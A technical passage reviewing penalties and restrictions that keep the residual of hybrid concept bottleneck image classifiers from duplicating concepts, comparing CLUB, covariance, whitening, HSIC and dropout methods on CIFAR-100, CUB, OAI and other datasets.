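This is a covariance penalty in which a learned, possibly nonlinear function of all the concepts replaces the individual concept columns. For a fixed q, independence does not minimize the penalty, because once the covariance reaches zero, the encoder can lower the penalty further by making the covariance negative. This creates a copy of the concept with its sign reversed. After the next update of q accounts for the reversed copy, the penalty pushes the encoder in the opposite direction.

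To prevent this oscillation, q has to keep up with the encoder, so a builder can give q several updates for each encoder update, or a higher learning rate. Mutual information is never negative, so an estimate that stays negative over many batches is a sign that q has fallen behind. The problem is harder to spot when the estimate stays positive, because the training curve looks good. In that case, a new q trained on the frozen model gives a much higher estimate than the final estimate from training.

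### Copies that a Gaussian q cannot detect

A q with constant variances responds only to changes in the residual's mean, so it would miss the copy from the previous section whose mean is zero whether or not the concept is present. Learned variances let q detect that copy because the residual's spread does depend on the concept.

Even then, CLUB fails to detect some other copies. Let r₁ be +1 or −1 depending on an irrelevant image detail, such as the direction the bird faces. Let r₂ equal r₁ if the concept is present and −r₁ if absent. Each dimension has mean 0 and variance 1 in both cases, so the best-fitting q is the same with and without the concept, and CLUB is zero. But the product r₁r₂ is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and a label predictor with a hidden layer can compute this product.

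A bigger network inside q would not help, because q outputs a separate normal distribution for each dimension, which cannot represent correlations between dimensions. A q with a full covariance matrix would detect this copy, though an encoder could in principle move the dependence into still higher-order patterns. It is unclear how often training finds such encodings, but the penalized objective favors them because they keep the label loss low without raising the penalty. If training does find one, the penalty is close to zero while the model remains accurate with random concepts.

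Shrinking the residual is a simpler way to lower the penalty, but with CLUB it should work only if the implementation limits the variance of q. Without a limit, q can adapt its variance to the new scale, so in principle shrinking doesn't lower CLUB as it would a penalty on raw covariances. Implementations often set a limit to keep the loss from exploding. Kashyap and colleagues restrict the logarithm of the variance to the range from −6 to 2, so the variance can't fall below about 0.0025. If the residual's standard deviation falls far below 0.05, q can't narrow enough to match it, and shrinking the residual lowers the penalty. Standardizing each residual dimension prevents this, as it does for the covariance penalty.

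### Noise in high dimensions

Finite data produce apparent dependence. Suppose a linear q predicts 64 residual dimensions from 112 concepts, fitted to CUB's 5,994 training images. Even if the residual is independent of the concepts, each concept accounts for about 1/5,994 of the variance of each dimension by chance. Evaluated on the same images, the estimate then averages

64 · 112 / (5,994 − 112) ≈ 1.2 nats.

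A flexible neural q can overfit much more. When the variables are independent, any fixed q gives zero on average over images that were not used to fit it. Anyone who reports a CLUB value should therefore compute it on held-out images.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that recent neural estimators fail or become unreliable when there are no more samples than dimensions, even on benchmarks with known answers. Cleaned CUB has 112 concepts, so a batch of 64 images has far fewer samples than dimensions. The training loop can still work because q keeps its weights between batches and so learns from the whole dataset. This helps only if the encoder changes slowly enough that what q learned from older batches still applies, which is another reason to raise γ gradually.

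### When the penalty empties the residual

A constant residual shares no information with anything, so it always brings the penalty to zero. Whether training moves towards it depends on γ.

In the example of the birds whose wings and tails match in 90% of cases, the label is the tail colour. A residual that stores the tail colour as 0 or 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with the wings, and its penalty under a Gaussian q is 1.78 nats. This residual reduces the label loss by the missing 0.47 bits, or 0.33 nats. If γ exceeds 0.33/1.78 ≈ 0.18, an empty residual has a lower total loss than this one. An independent encoding would have a lower loss than either, but training may not find it.

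An empty residual is the easiest failure to notice, because accuracy before any correction falls towards that of a plain bottleneck and replacing the residual with another image's makes no difference. On CIFAR-100, accuracy would drop from about 60% to about 11%. A sweep over γ should therefore record accuracy both before correction and with random concepts, since choosing γ by the second measure alone would favour an empty residual.

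Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that when concept annotations are noisy, as in raw CUB, the penalty only does harm, because it makes the label predictor use incorrect concepts. The penalty is also unsuitable for models such as that of Marcou and colleagues, which rely on dependence between the concepts and the residual to update the residual after a correction.

### Checking with a different estimator

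The final value of the penalty is weak evidence of whether the residual still duplicates concepts, because the encoder was trained to reduce that particular estimate. Checking for duplication requires freezing the model and fitting a new estimator. Zabounidis and colleagues refitted CLUB after training, which detects dependence that the original q missed because it had fallen behind the encoder. But a new q of the same type has the same limitations, so it would still miss the copy in r₁r₂.

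Lower bounds are useful here, because a high value on held-out images cannot come from a loose bound. (Chance variation between images can still affect it.) An ordinary probe already supplies one. If a classifier predicts the concepts from the residual, then

I(c; r) ≥ H(c) − the classifier's cross-entropy on new images.

On CIFAR-100, the superclass has an entropy of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. If a probe reaches a cross-entropy of 2.2 nats, the residual contains at least 0.8 nats of information about the superclass, whatever the CLUB estimate is. A low estimate is reassuring only if several kinds of probe, including nonlinear ones, agree.

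The probe and the penalty also predict in opposite directions, so they miss different dependencies. The penalty predicts each residual dimension from all concepts together, so it detects a residual that stores c₁ XOR c₂ but misses patterns across residual dimensions, such as the product r₁r₂. A nonlinear probe reads all residual dimensions together and detects that product, but it misses c₁ XOR c₂ if it predicts the concepts one at a time.

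Published comparisons of mutual information estimators give reason for caution. Kashyap and colleagues applied three to sets of speech features: MINE, which gives a lower bound; CLUB, which gives an upper bound; and KSG, which uses distances between neighbouring data points.

| Pair of feature sets | MINE | CLUB | KSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| emotional, linguistic | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| emotional, pathological | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
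| linguistic, pathological | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| voice source, vocal tract | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The CLUB estimate, supposedly an upper bound, is below the KSG estimate for every pair and far below it for the first three. Either estimate could be wrong, since the feature sets have up to 33 dimensions and each dataset contributed only 500 samples. Kashyap and colleagues nevertheless interpret the low CLUB values as evidence of near independence even in the worst case. That conclusion would need evidence that q fitted well. The emotional and pathological sets also both include measures of voice quality, which alone should make their true mutual information large if both sets describe the same recordings.

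### Adversaries and kernel measures

The adversary that Koh and colleagues suggested for the side channel could be a network trained to predict the concepts from the residual, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. This minimizes a probe's lower bound on the mutual information, so the encoder can reduce its loss by making the current adversary's predictions worse without removing the information. Rewarding wrong predictions also encourages reversed copies of the concepts, as with a lagging q. A better target is for the adversary to do no better than guessing each concept's base rate.

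Another kind of adversary tries to distinguish matched pairs of concepts and residual from shuffled ones. For the best possible discriminator, the log-odds of "matched" equal log [p(c, r) / (p(c) p(r))], and their average over matched pairs is the mutual information. Sun and colleagues describe this as a common alternative to variational upper bounds and note that both need an extra network and alternating training. According to *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), the usual objectives for such discriminators give lower bounds on mutual information, so they are better suited to checking a model than to training it.

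Cheng and colleagues' digit experiments allow an indirect comparison. A domain-adversarial network, which trains its features against a classifier that predicts which dataset an image came from, reached 81.5% accuracy on MNIST-M, compared with 93.7% for CLUB. But the two systems differ in more than the penalty, and neither has a concept layer.

Kernel measures do not need a second network. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares two tables of similarities within a batch. K contains the similarity of every pair of residuals, and L the similarity of every pair of concept vectors. With H as the matrix that subtracts means,

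HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (N − 1)².

With Gaussian kernels, where similarity falls off with squared distance, the expected value of HSIC in large samples is zero only if the concepts and residual are independent. For one yes-or-no concept present in half of the images, HSIC is proportional to how much more similar the residuals are for pairs of images with the same concept value than for pairs with different values. A Gaussian kernel on the residual detects both the copy with zero mean and the copy in r₁r₂.

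HSIC also has its minimum at independence, so the encoder can't lower the penalty further by encoding the concepts in reverse. Its weak point is the kernel width, the distance at which two residuals stop counting as similar. If the width is fixed, the encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking the residuals until the kernel treats them all as similar. When the residual has many dimensions, the distances between images become nearly equal, and a small batch may not reveal that the residual depends on the concepts.

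Sun and colleagues use a related idea called pair-switching to remove label information from the unlabelled part of a representation. For each image, let pos be the sum of its exponentiated similarities to images with the same label, and neg the corresponding sum for images with other labels. A standard contrastive loss, −log [pos/(pos + neg)], pulls images with the same label together. Pair-switching instead minimizes −log [neg/(pos + neg)] until the representation no longer groups images by label. In a hybrid model, the concept values would replace the label, and the residual would replace the unlabelled part. The loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so shrinking the residual has no effect on the loss. But the residual's length could still encode a concept, so the residual would need to be scaled to unit length before it reached the label predictor.

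Some designs do not measure the dependence between the concepts and the residual. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) uses a loss that limits how much the concept-irrelevant features influence the predicted class. When the concept set is incomplete, such a limit also discourages the residual from providing useful information that the concepts lack.

The 2023 comparison by Zabounidis and colleagues included neither an adversary nor HSIC. Anyone who prefers one of them will have to use the random-concept and random-residual tests to measure how it affects corrections.

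### From game-playing agents to image classifiers

Researchers first used CLUB in hybrid concept models for reinforcement learning. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained agents for a game of deception in which a team tries to get close to a target landmark without letting an adversary find out which landmark it is. The concepts were each agent's beliefs about which landmark is the target and how much each team member's distance counts towards the reward. A residual carried whatever else the agent needed from its observations.

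The training loss was a weighted sum of the reinforcement-learning loss, the loss on the beliefs and the CLUB penalty. q was trained on every batch with a separate loss. Only the loss on the beliefs updated the belief predictor. Oguntola and colleagues preferred CLUB to whitening because CLUB doesn't remove correlations among the beliefs.

When all agents had beliefs and a penalized residual, the team's average reward rose from 1.89 to 2.21 over five training runs. This does not show that the penalty helped, because the experiment had no agents with beliefs and an unpenalized residual. It also did not include corrections of the beliefs.

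Zabounidis and colleagues, including Oguntola, applied the two losses to image classifiers almost unchanged. In their comparison, CLUB was the only penalty that made CIFAR-100 models depend strongly on the concepts. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2026) extends the tests to five datasets and reports that penalizing mutual information makes models rely on their concepts again without reducing accuracy.

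## Accuracy and responsiveness of the penalties compared

In 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues ran the same tests on hybrids trained with the covariance penalty, iterative normalization, CLUB (the mutual-information penalty) or no penalty. They knew of no earlier work that had measured how such methods affect duplication.

### Design and results

Each model starts from an image network pretrained on ImageNet. The label predictor has one layer on CIFAR-100 and CUB and three on OAI, so only the OAI models can combine concepts and residual nonlinearly. The residual sizes are powers of two, up to 32 dimensions on CIFAR-100 and 64 on the other datasets. All results are averages over three random seeds.

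The label predictor learns from true concepts, and the label loss reaches the image network only through the residual. Zabounidis and colleagues call this semi-independent training.

The table gives accuracies in percent, apparently for the largest residual on each dataset. The rows for the plain bottleneck and for no penalty repeat earlier figures for comparison.

| Dataset | Model | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
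|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | plain bottleneck | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | no penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | covariance penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| | iterative normalization | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| | CLUB | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| CUB, raw | plain bottleneck | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| | no penalty | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| | covariance penalty | 76 | 77 | 72 | 2 |
| | iterative normalization | 77 | 79 | 74 | 2 |
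| | CLUB | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |
| CUB, cleaned | plain bottleneck | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | no penalty | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | covariance penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| | iterative normalization | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| | CLUB | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| OAI | plain bottleneck | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| | no penalty | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | covariance penalty | 72 | 82 | 56 | 57 |
| | iterative normalization | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
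| | CLUB | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

Training on true concepts didn't prevent duplication by itself. On cleaned CUB, the label predictor of the unpenalized hybrid received a complete set of correct attributes for every training image, yet the model still identified 75% of test birds when it was given another bird's attributes. This is probably because a pretrained network can fit about 6,000 training photographs almost perfectly. On those photographs, the residual then predicts the species as well as the true attributes do, so the label loss is about the same whichever the label predictor uses. The difference appears only on new photographs, where the residual makes mistakes.

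### CIFAR-100

All four hybrids have 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 before any change to the concepts, so the penalties don't reduce accuracy there. But the hybrids differ greatly in how they respond to the concepts. Replacing the predicted superclasses with the true ones raises accuracy to 83% for the CLUB model and 72% for the unpenalized hybrid. Replacing them with random ones lowers it to 8% for CLUB and 59% for the unpenalized hybrid.

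CLUB's results in the two random tests are close to those of an ideal residual that holds only the position within the superclass. Some duplication may remain, since its 60% before any change is slightly more than such a residual would allow.

Neither linear method helped on this dataset. Accuracy with random superclasses stayed at 59% for both, and iterative normalization lowered accuracy with true superclasses from 72% to 68%. That drop has no obvious explanation and may be due to chance.

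### Complete concept sets

On cleaned CUB, iterative normalization and CLUB both reach 96% accuracy with true concepts, three points above the unpenalized hybrid. With random concepts, accuracy falls to 19% with CLUB but only to 60% with iterative normalization. The model with iterative normalization therefore classifies three out of five birds correctly from the residual, whatever attributes are in the concept slots.

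The two models are equally good for someone who corrects every attribute. The difference matters to someone who reads the predicted attributes as the reason for the label, or who changes one to see its effect, because the label will often stay the same in the model with iterative normalization. CLUB doesn't remove the problem entirely either, since its 19% is well above the plain bottleneck's 2%.

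On OAI, the two methods perform about the same on the random-concept test. Iterative normalization scores 38% and CLUB 40%, both close to the plain bottleneck's 39%, which is the floor for this test. They differ on the random-residual test, where replacing the residual lowers accuracy from 71% to 56% with iterative normalization but only from 67% to 66% with CLUB. The iterative normalization model seems to need concepts and residual together. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy with true concepts, 90% against CLUB's 94%, to this reliance on the residual. Its three-layer label predictor may be part of the cause, since hidden layers can use the nonlinear dependence that whitening leaves in place.

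The covariance penalty had weaker effects. It lowered accuracy with random concepts from 75% to 61% on cleaned CUB and from 67% to 56% on OAI. But it raised accuracy with true concepts by only one point on cleaned CUB and four points on OAI.

Once all concepts are correct, CLUB is three points behind the plain bottleneck on cleaned CUB and two behind on OAI, while iterative normalization is six points behind on OAI. Zabounidis and colleagues write that both methods come within a couple of percent of the plain bottleneck, which is fair for CLUB but understates the gap for iterative normalization on OAI.

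These results are for correcting all concepts at once. Zabounidis and colleagues also varied the share of concepts they replaced, but they plotted the effect only for incorrect values. The comparison therefore doesn't show which penalty would help most when someone corrects only a few concepts, such as three of CUB's 112 attributes.

### What the penalties cost

Before correction, the covariance penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy. Iterative normalization lowered accuracy by one point on OAI and had no effect on the other datasets. CLUB did not lower it on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by three points on each version of CUB (from 76% to 73% and from 79% to 76%) and by five points on OAI (from 72% to 67%).

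Part of CLUB's accuracy loss comes from removing duplication, which is its purpose. The unpenalized hybrid beats the plain bottleneck by four points on cleaned CUB and three on OAI, even though both concept sets are complete. With a complete set, this advantage comes from duplication, so a penalty that removes the duplication also removes the advantage. On cleaned CUB, CLUB loses three of the four points.

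On OAI, the CLUB model loses all three points gained from the residual and another two, ending below the plain bottleneck's 69%. The extra two-point loss needs a different explanation. The CLUB model is also two points behind the plain bottleneck when both receive true concepts, and its own residual contributes only about one point. The simplest explanation is that a nearly useless residual slightly disturbs the label predictor. Alternatively, the penalty may worsen concept predictions by changing the image features that the concept predictor shares with the residual. Comparing concept accuracy with and without the penalty would test this.

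A penalty that does not reduce accuracy on a complete concept set is suspect. On cleaned CUB, the two linear methods keep their full four-point accuracy advantage over the plain bottleneck, and they also keep about 60% accuracy with random concepts.

Whether CLUB's cost is worth paying depends on how often people correct the model. Suppose they correct all concepts for a share p of the images, chosen at random. Expected accuracy is then

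(1 − p) · accuracy with no change + p · accuracy with true concepts.

On OAI this gives 67 + 27p for CLUB and 72 + 6p for no penalty, where p is the fraction of X-rays that people correct, so CLUB scores higher once p exceeds 5/21, or about 24%. On cleaned CUB the break-even point is 50%. On CIFAR-100 CLUB scores higher as soon as people correct any images, and on raw CUB it scores lower even if they correct every image.

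The same calculation for all five models shows which one is the most accurate:

| Dataset | Most accurate model, by share of images corrected |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CLUB at any share |
| CUB, raw | iterative normalization at any share |
| CUB, cleaned | iterative normalization up to 57%, then the plain bottleneck |
| OAI | covariance penalty up to 11%, iterative normalization up to 25%, then the plain bottleneck |

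CLUB is not the best choice at any share on either complete set. On cleaned CUB it matches iterative normalization only at 100%, where the plain bottleneck beats both. The thresholds are rough because they depend on differences of a few points. They would also change if people corrected mainly doubtful images, or only a few concepts per image. The calculation also leaves out how far the concepts can be trusted as an explanation, which is where CLUB does best.

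Still, it matches a concession by Zabounidis and colleagues that, with a complete concept set, corrections work no better with a residual than in a plain bottleneck. The practical case for a penalty therefore depends on incomplete sets. In this comparison that means CIFAR-100, because the other incomplete set has noisy annotations. CIFAR-100's one concept is a category built from the classes themselves. Zabounidis and colleagues call for tests on more datasets like CIFAR-100.

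### Residual size

On cleaned CUB and OAI, accuracy with true concepts fell steadily as the residual grew, either with no penalty or with the covariance penalty. It stayed roughly level with iterative normalization and CLUB. This pattern is expected when the concept set is complete, because a wider residual then only adds room for duplication.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy with true superclasses peaked when the residual had about two dimensions and then declined, both without a penalty and with the covariance penalty. With CLUB, it kept improving as the residual grew.

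A peak at such a small size makes sense, because the position within a superclass takes up little room. Even one dimension is enough in principle. Give the five positions the values b₁ to b₅ on a line, let r be the residual, and let the label predictor add

b_k · r − b_k²/2

to the score of each class in position k. This is linear in r, and it is largest for the position whose value is closest to r. A large bonus for every class in the right superclass does the rest. A second dimension allows the positions to lie on a circle, further apart. Additional dimensions then mostly leave room for the superclass, and, as in the earlier example with weight decay, each extra copy takes weight away from the concept slot.

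In real images, however, the features that distinguish a whale from a dolphin are not much use for telling a rose from a tulip, so a wider residual can still help. CLUB's continued gains suggest that it does, provided that something stops the residual from filling up with superclass information.

Because of this peak, the main table may overstate CLUB's advantage on CIFAR-100. If its results there use a 32-dimensional residual, the unpenalized hybrid is at an unfavourable size, and the 11-point gap in accuracy with true superclasses is larger than it would be against a hybrid with a small, well-chosen residual.

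Kalampalikis and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their model, where widening the side channel may improve performance but makes the concepts less important. They also found that the side channel mainly supports classes that the concepts alone cannot predict, which is the intended role of a residual.

On raw CUB, every method improved steadily as the residual grew. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to a label predictor that hardly uses the concepts, which leaves little responsiveness for a wider residual to reduce.

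### Why CLUB hurts with noisy attributes

With raw CUB attributes, correcting concepts can lower accuracy even in a plain bottleneck, from 47% with predicted attributes to 37% with annotated ones. The concept predictor is trained on conflicting annotations, so it probably learns something like the average opinion about birds that look alike. Correcting a concept replaces that average with one crowdworker's answer, which is less reliable.

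An independence penalty makes annotation noise more harmful, because it keeps information about the attributes out of the residual even when the concepts hold only a noisy version of it. Suppose half of all birds have black wings and crowdworkers get the wing colour wrong 20% of the time. The annotation then contains 1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits about the wing colour, where H(0.2) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability 0.2. A residual that stored the colour visible in the photograph would give the label predictor the full bit. But it would share 0.28 bits with the annotation, so a penalty computed on the annotations would push the colour out of the residual, and the label predictor would lose the other 0.72 bits.

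The XOR encoding from the earlier bird example doesn't work here. To be independent of the annotation and still reveal the true colour, the residual would have to record whether the crowdworker made a mistake, which the photograph doesn't show.

If the penalty uses predicted attributes instead, it removes even more of the wing colour from the residual when the concept predictor is good. In semi-independent training, the label predictor is trained on the noisy annotations, so it learns to give the wing slot less weight than the predicted value warrants.

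Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the penalty only does harm on raw CUB, and they cite the random-concept test, where CLUB is the only method with a very different result, 54% against 74% for the unpenalized hybrid. This is odd evidence, since the same drop counts as success on CIFAR-100. The other two columns are better evidence. CLUB lowers accuracy from 76% to 73% before any correction, and setting every attribute to its annotated value raises it only to 75%, still slightly below the unpenalized model without corrections.

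The plain bottleneck reaches 99% accuracy on cleaned CUB when given the true concepts, which suggests that better annotations would help more than a different penalty. Part of that gain, however, comes from all images of a species having identical attributes.

### The 2026 successor

*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis and colleagues, 2026) adds two datasets to the three used in 2023: CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs with annotated attributes, and AA2, presumably Animals with Attributes 2. Marcou and colleagues also use Animals with Attributes 2, which they describe as 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. They consider the 85 concepts complete and keep only nine when they need an incomplete set.

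The 2026 study calls duplication "concept-residual overlap". It defines measures of the overlap and of its effects on interpretability, concept importance and corrections. Hybrids without a penalty showed significant overlap. According to the abstract, penalizing mutual information restored reliance on concepts and the robustness of corrections "without sacrificing predictive performance".

That phrase is hard to square with losses of three and five points in 2023, unless the standard of comparison is a plain bottleneck. The 2023 results look quite different against the two possible baselines:

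| Dataset | CLUB compared with the plain bottleneck | CLUB compared with the unpenalized hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +49 points | 0 |
| CUB, raw | +26 points | −3 points |
| CUB, cleaned | +1 point | −3 points |
| OAI | −2 points | −5 points |

The abstract doesn't specify the baseline. If it is the plain bottleneck, the claim is already nearly true of the 2023 models, but if it is the unpenalized hybrid, the claim is true of them only on CIFAR-100. The 2023 paper used the more lenient standard when it reported that the best methods matched baseline performance on every dataset with complete concepts, although CLUB was two points short on OAI.

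The choice of concept sets could also explain the difference. The full title of the 2026 study refers to incomplete concept sets, which leave the residual with useful information to add after the penalty removes the duplication. The CIFAR-100 concept set, with which CLUB did not reduce accuracy in 2023, is also incomplete. Better tuning or a better-fitted estimator might also have reduced the loss. Anyone building a hybrid with a nearly complete concept set should still allow for a loss of three to five points of accuracy compared with an unpenalized hybrid, and measure it.

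### Seeds, weights and authors

With three runs per method, a difference between two averages is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs (by a t-test that assumes equal spread). CLUB's five-point drop in accuracy on OAI is therefore significant if the standard deviation is below 2.2 points, and its three-point drop on cleaned CUB if it is below 1.3. The two-point difference between CLUB and the plain bottleneck on OAI is significant only if the standard deviation is below 0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues plot standard deviations for the three tests but give accuracy before any change only as an average, so it's unclear which of the drops are real. With random concepts, the difference between accuracies of 59% and 8% would be significant even if the standard deviation were 20 points.

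The penalty weights are a bigger concern because the 2023 comparison does not state them for the covariance penalty or CLUB, and it reports only one result per method. CLUB had the largest effect and the largest loss of accuracy on three of the four tasks (on OAI, iterative normalization matched its effect in the random-concept test), but a higher weight on CLUB would produce the same pattern. The linear methods may also have been at a disadvantage if the experiments used the printed covariance formula and only two steps of iterative normalization, both of which have the shortcomings explained earlier.

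The comparison shows only that one version of CLUB beat one version of each rival. Comparing the methods themselves would require training each with several weights or numbers of steps, then comparing accuracy with random concepts among models that are equally accurate before the concepts are changed. The CIFAR-100 results come closest to this, since all four models start at 60% accuracy, and CLUB's lead there is very large.

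The two studies are not independent, because the 2023 paper's six authors also wrote its successor, with one additional co-author. Members of the same group had earlier brought both whitening and CLUB into hybrid models. Marcou and colleagues, who work at other universities, compared their model with bottlenecks that use binary concepts, a version that models correlations among concepts, and concept embedding models. None of these baselines has an independence penalty, so these experiments neither confirm nor contradict CLUB's advantage.

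## Limiting the residual's size, availability and influence

A penalty on correlation or mutual information works only as well as it measures what the residual shares with the concepts. Other methods avoid this measurement by restricting the residual itself. They make it narrow, switch it off during part of the training, or penalize the label predictor for depending on it. The main risk is that most of these restrictions can suppress useful information along with copied concepts.

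### Width

A narrow residual has less room for copies, but even one dimension can do a lot of damage, because it doesn't have to copy the concepts one by one. Suppose the label is "yes" when at least two of three concepts are present. A single residual dimension can store s, the sum of the three predicted concepts, and the label predictor can compute the score

0.25·(c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + 0.75·s − 1.5.

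If the first two concepts are present but the model misses the second, s is 1 and the score is −0.5, which means "no". Correcting the second concept raises the score only to −0.25, so the label stays wrong. The same method works with 112 concepts, because the residual only has to store the label score.

Binary residual dimensions hold less information than continuous ones, but a few can still identify the class. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* that about log₂ n yes-or-no values can distinguish n classes. Eight binary units are enough to identify all 200 species in CUB, and a linear label predictor can read the code by giving each species one point for every unit that matches its code. On CIFAR-100, encoding the position within the superclass takes three units and encoding the whole class takes seven, so the gap between enough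 capacity and too much is small.

The residual's width still matters in practice. Marcou and colleagues found that corrections worked with 20 residual units but had almost no effect with 500, unless they added a loss on corrected concepts. Capacity can't explain this, since even 20 binary units have about a million possible patterns. A more likely reason is that training spreads the label predictor's weight over all useful inputs, as in the earlier example with weight decay, and 500 units take more of it than 20.

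The narrow residual also lost very little accuracy relative to an ordinary network, so a wider one could hardly have done better. On CUB with 22 concepts, the model with 20 residual units, trained without a loss on corrected concepts, reached 64.4%, compared with 49.0% for a similar model without a residual and 64.8% for an ordinary network. On Animals with Attributes 2 with nine concepts, the figures were 91.9%, 68.4% and 92.5%.

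A builder has to choose the residual's width on validation data. As a rough minimum, the residual needs enough units to tell apart the classes in the largest group that shares the same concept values. For CIFAR-100 that group has five classes, so the minimum is three binary units. Trained models usually need more. When Shang and colleagues added residual dimensions to an existing concept model for CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at around 15 dimensions, although four binary units could identify all ten classes.

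A reasonable way to choose the residual's width is to start near the minimum and double it until validation accuracy stops rising, training with several seeds at each width. Among widths whose accuracy differs by no more than the spread between seeds, the builder should choose the one whose model is most accurate when given the true concepts, since accuracy without this correction gives no reason to prefer a narrower model.

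Removing the residual altogether can lower accuracy. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a language model whose internal state is the sum of a part for known concepts, a part for unknown concepts and a remainder that neither part reconstructs. Removing the remainder raised the concepts' share of each prediction to 100%, but only because no other part was left. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a short text, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance, and Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder.

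### Limiting the number of bits

Limiting the residual's information would be more precise than limiting its width. The standard method adds noise to the residual and penalizes the encoder for overcoming it. No published hybrid concept model appears to do this. The closest designs use binary units, as Marcou and colleagues do. Each sampled unit carries at most one bit, but training can push its probability to 0 or 1, where sampling adds no noise. With 500 units the limit is 500 bits, though identifying a species takes fewer than eight.

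The method would work as follows. For each residual dimension d, the encoder outputs a mean μ_d(x) and a standard deviation σ_d(x), and the model draws the residual from that normal distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution,

½ Σ_d [μ_d² + σ_d² − 1 − ln σ_d²],

averaged over images. This average is an upper bound on I(x; r), the information that the residual contains about the image. The residual can't reveal more about the concepts than it does about the image, so the same number also caps duplication.

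A penalty on the information in the residual could remove copies of the concepts without measuring them. For example, CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each. If the label predictor receives the true superclass during training, storing which of its five classes an image belongs to takes at least ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats and lowers the label loss by the same amount. Copying the superclass takes at least ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats and doesn't lower the label loss. With an ideal encoder, any penalty weight between 0 and 1 would therefore keep the class information and remove the copy. The workable range would be smaller in practice because a normal distribution represents discrete codes inefficiently.

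The penalty would also share a problem with independence penalties. In the earlier wing-and-tail example, storing the tail colour takes 1 bit, while the XOR encoding supplies the same missing information in 0.47. A limit on bits therefore favours the encoding that produces wrong labels when someone corrects the wings.

*The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2020) describes a related method for models with a standard input and an optional, "privileged" one. A small network uses only the standard input to compute how much capacity the optional input gets, and a divergence penalty bounds how much information the model uses from the optional input. The model learns to use the optional input only when necessary. In a hybrid, the concepts would be the standard input and the residual the optional one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

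### Dropping the whole residual

Kalampalikis and colleagues drop the entire residual with probability p during training. Their model, CREAM (Concept REAsoning Model), lets its designer specify which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. The residual ends in one number per class, each connected only to its own class, so it is wide enough to hold a complete second classifier. After training, the residual is normally present, but a user can switch it off to get a prediction from concepts alone.

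On average, training then minimizes

(1 − p) · label loss with the residual + p · label loss without it.

The second term can only fall if the label predictor uses the concepts well. In the earlier example with one concept, a perfect copy and the score w_c·c + w_r·r − 2, different weight splits therefore no longer give the same loss. The loss is now lower when more of the weight is on the concept. The table shows the best split for different values of p, with weight decay adjusted so that the weights add up to 4.

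| p | w_c | w_r | Score after correcting a missed concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |

If the residual holds a single copy, the correction succeeds for any p above zero. A wider residual needs a higher p. With 20 copies, p must exceed about 0.82 by the same calculation.

Ordinary dropout removes units independently, so it rarely removes every copy of a concept that is stored in many residual units. If 20 units each hold a copy and each is dropped with probability p = 0.8, all 20 are missing in only about 1% of cases (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). In the other 99%, the label predictor can still read the concept from the residual. Ordinary dropout even encourages the model to store several copies, since a concept stored in many units is less likely to disappear.

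Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend the smallest p that keeps Concept Channel Importance (CCI), the concepts' share of the credit for the predictions, above 0.5 without hurting accuracy. They suggest p = 0.8 as a default. They also advise first training a classifier on the true concepts to see how complete the concept set is, because a less complete set needs a higher p. For their own main models, however, they say they chose the highest dropout rate among the best configurations, and most of the resulting CCI values are far above 0.5.

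### What dropout did in CREAM

Kalampalikis and colleagues tested CREAM on CUB with the cleaned concepts, on CelebA (predicting a smile from seven facial attributes) and on two versions of FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The incomplete version has eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts don't distinguish between three kinds of top or between three kinds of shoe, so a classifier given the true concepts gets 60% accuracy. The complete version adds three concepts for the season.

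The table gives accuracies in percent. The model without a residual was trained separately. The values in the columns for random concepts and random residual are the accuracy with the residual minus the published drops under shuffling.

| Dataset | p | No residual | With residual | Random concepts | Random residual | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, incomplete | 0.9 | 57.1 | 92.4 | 33 | 57 | 0.80 |
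| FashionMNIST, complete | 0.8 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 20 | 89 | 0.94 |
| CUB, cleaned | 0.8 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 1 | 72 | 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 51 | 80 | 0.92 |

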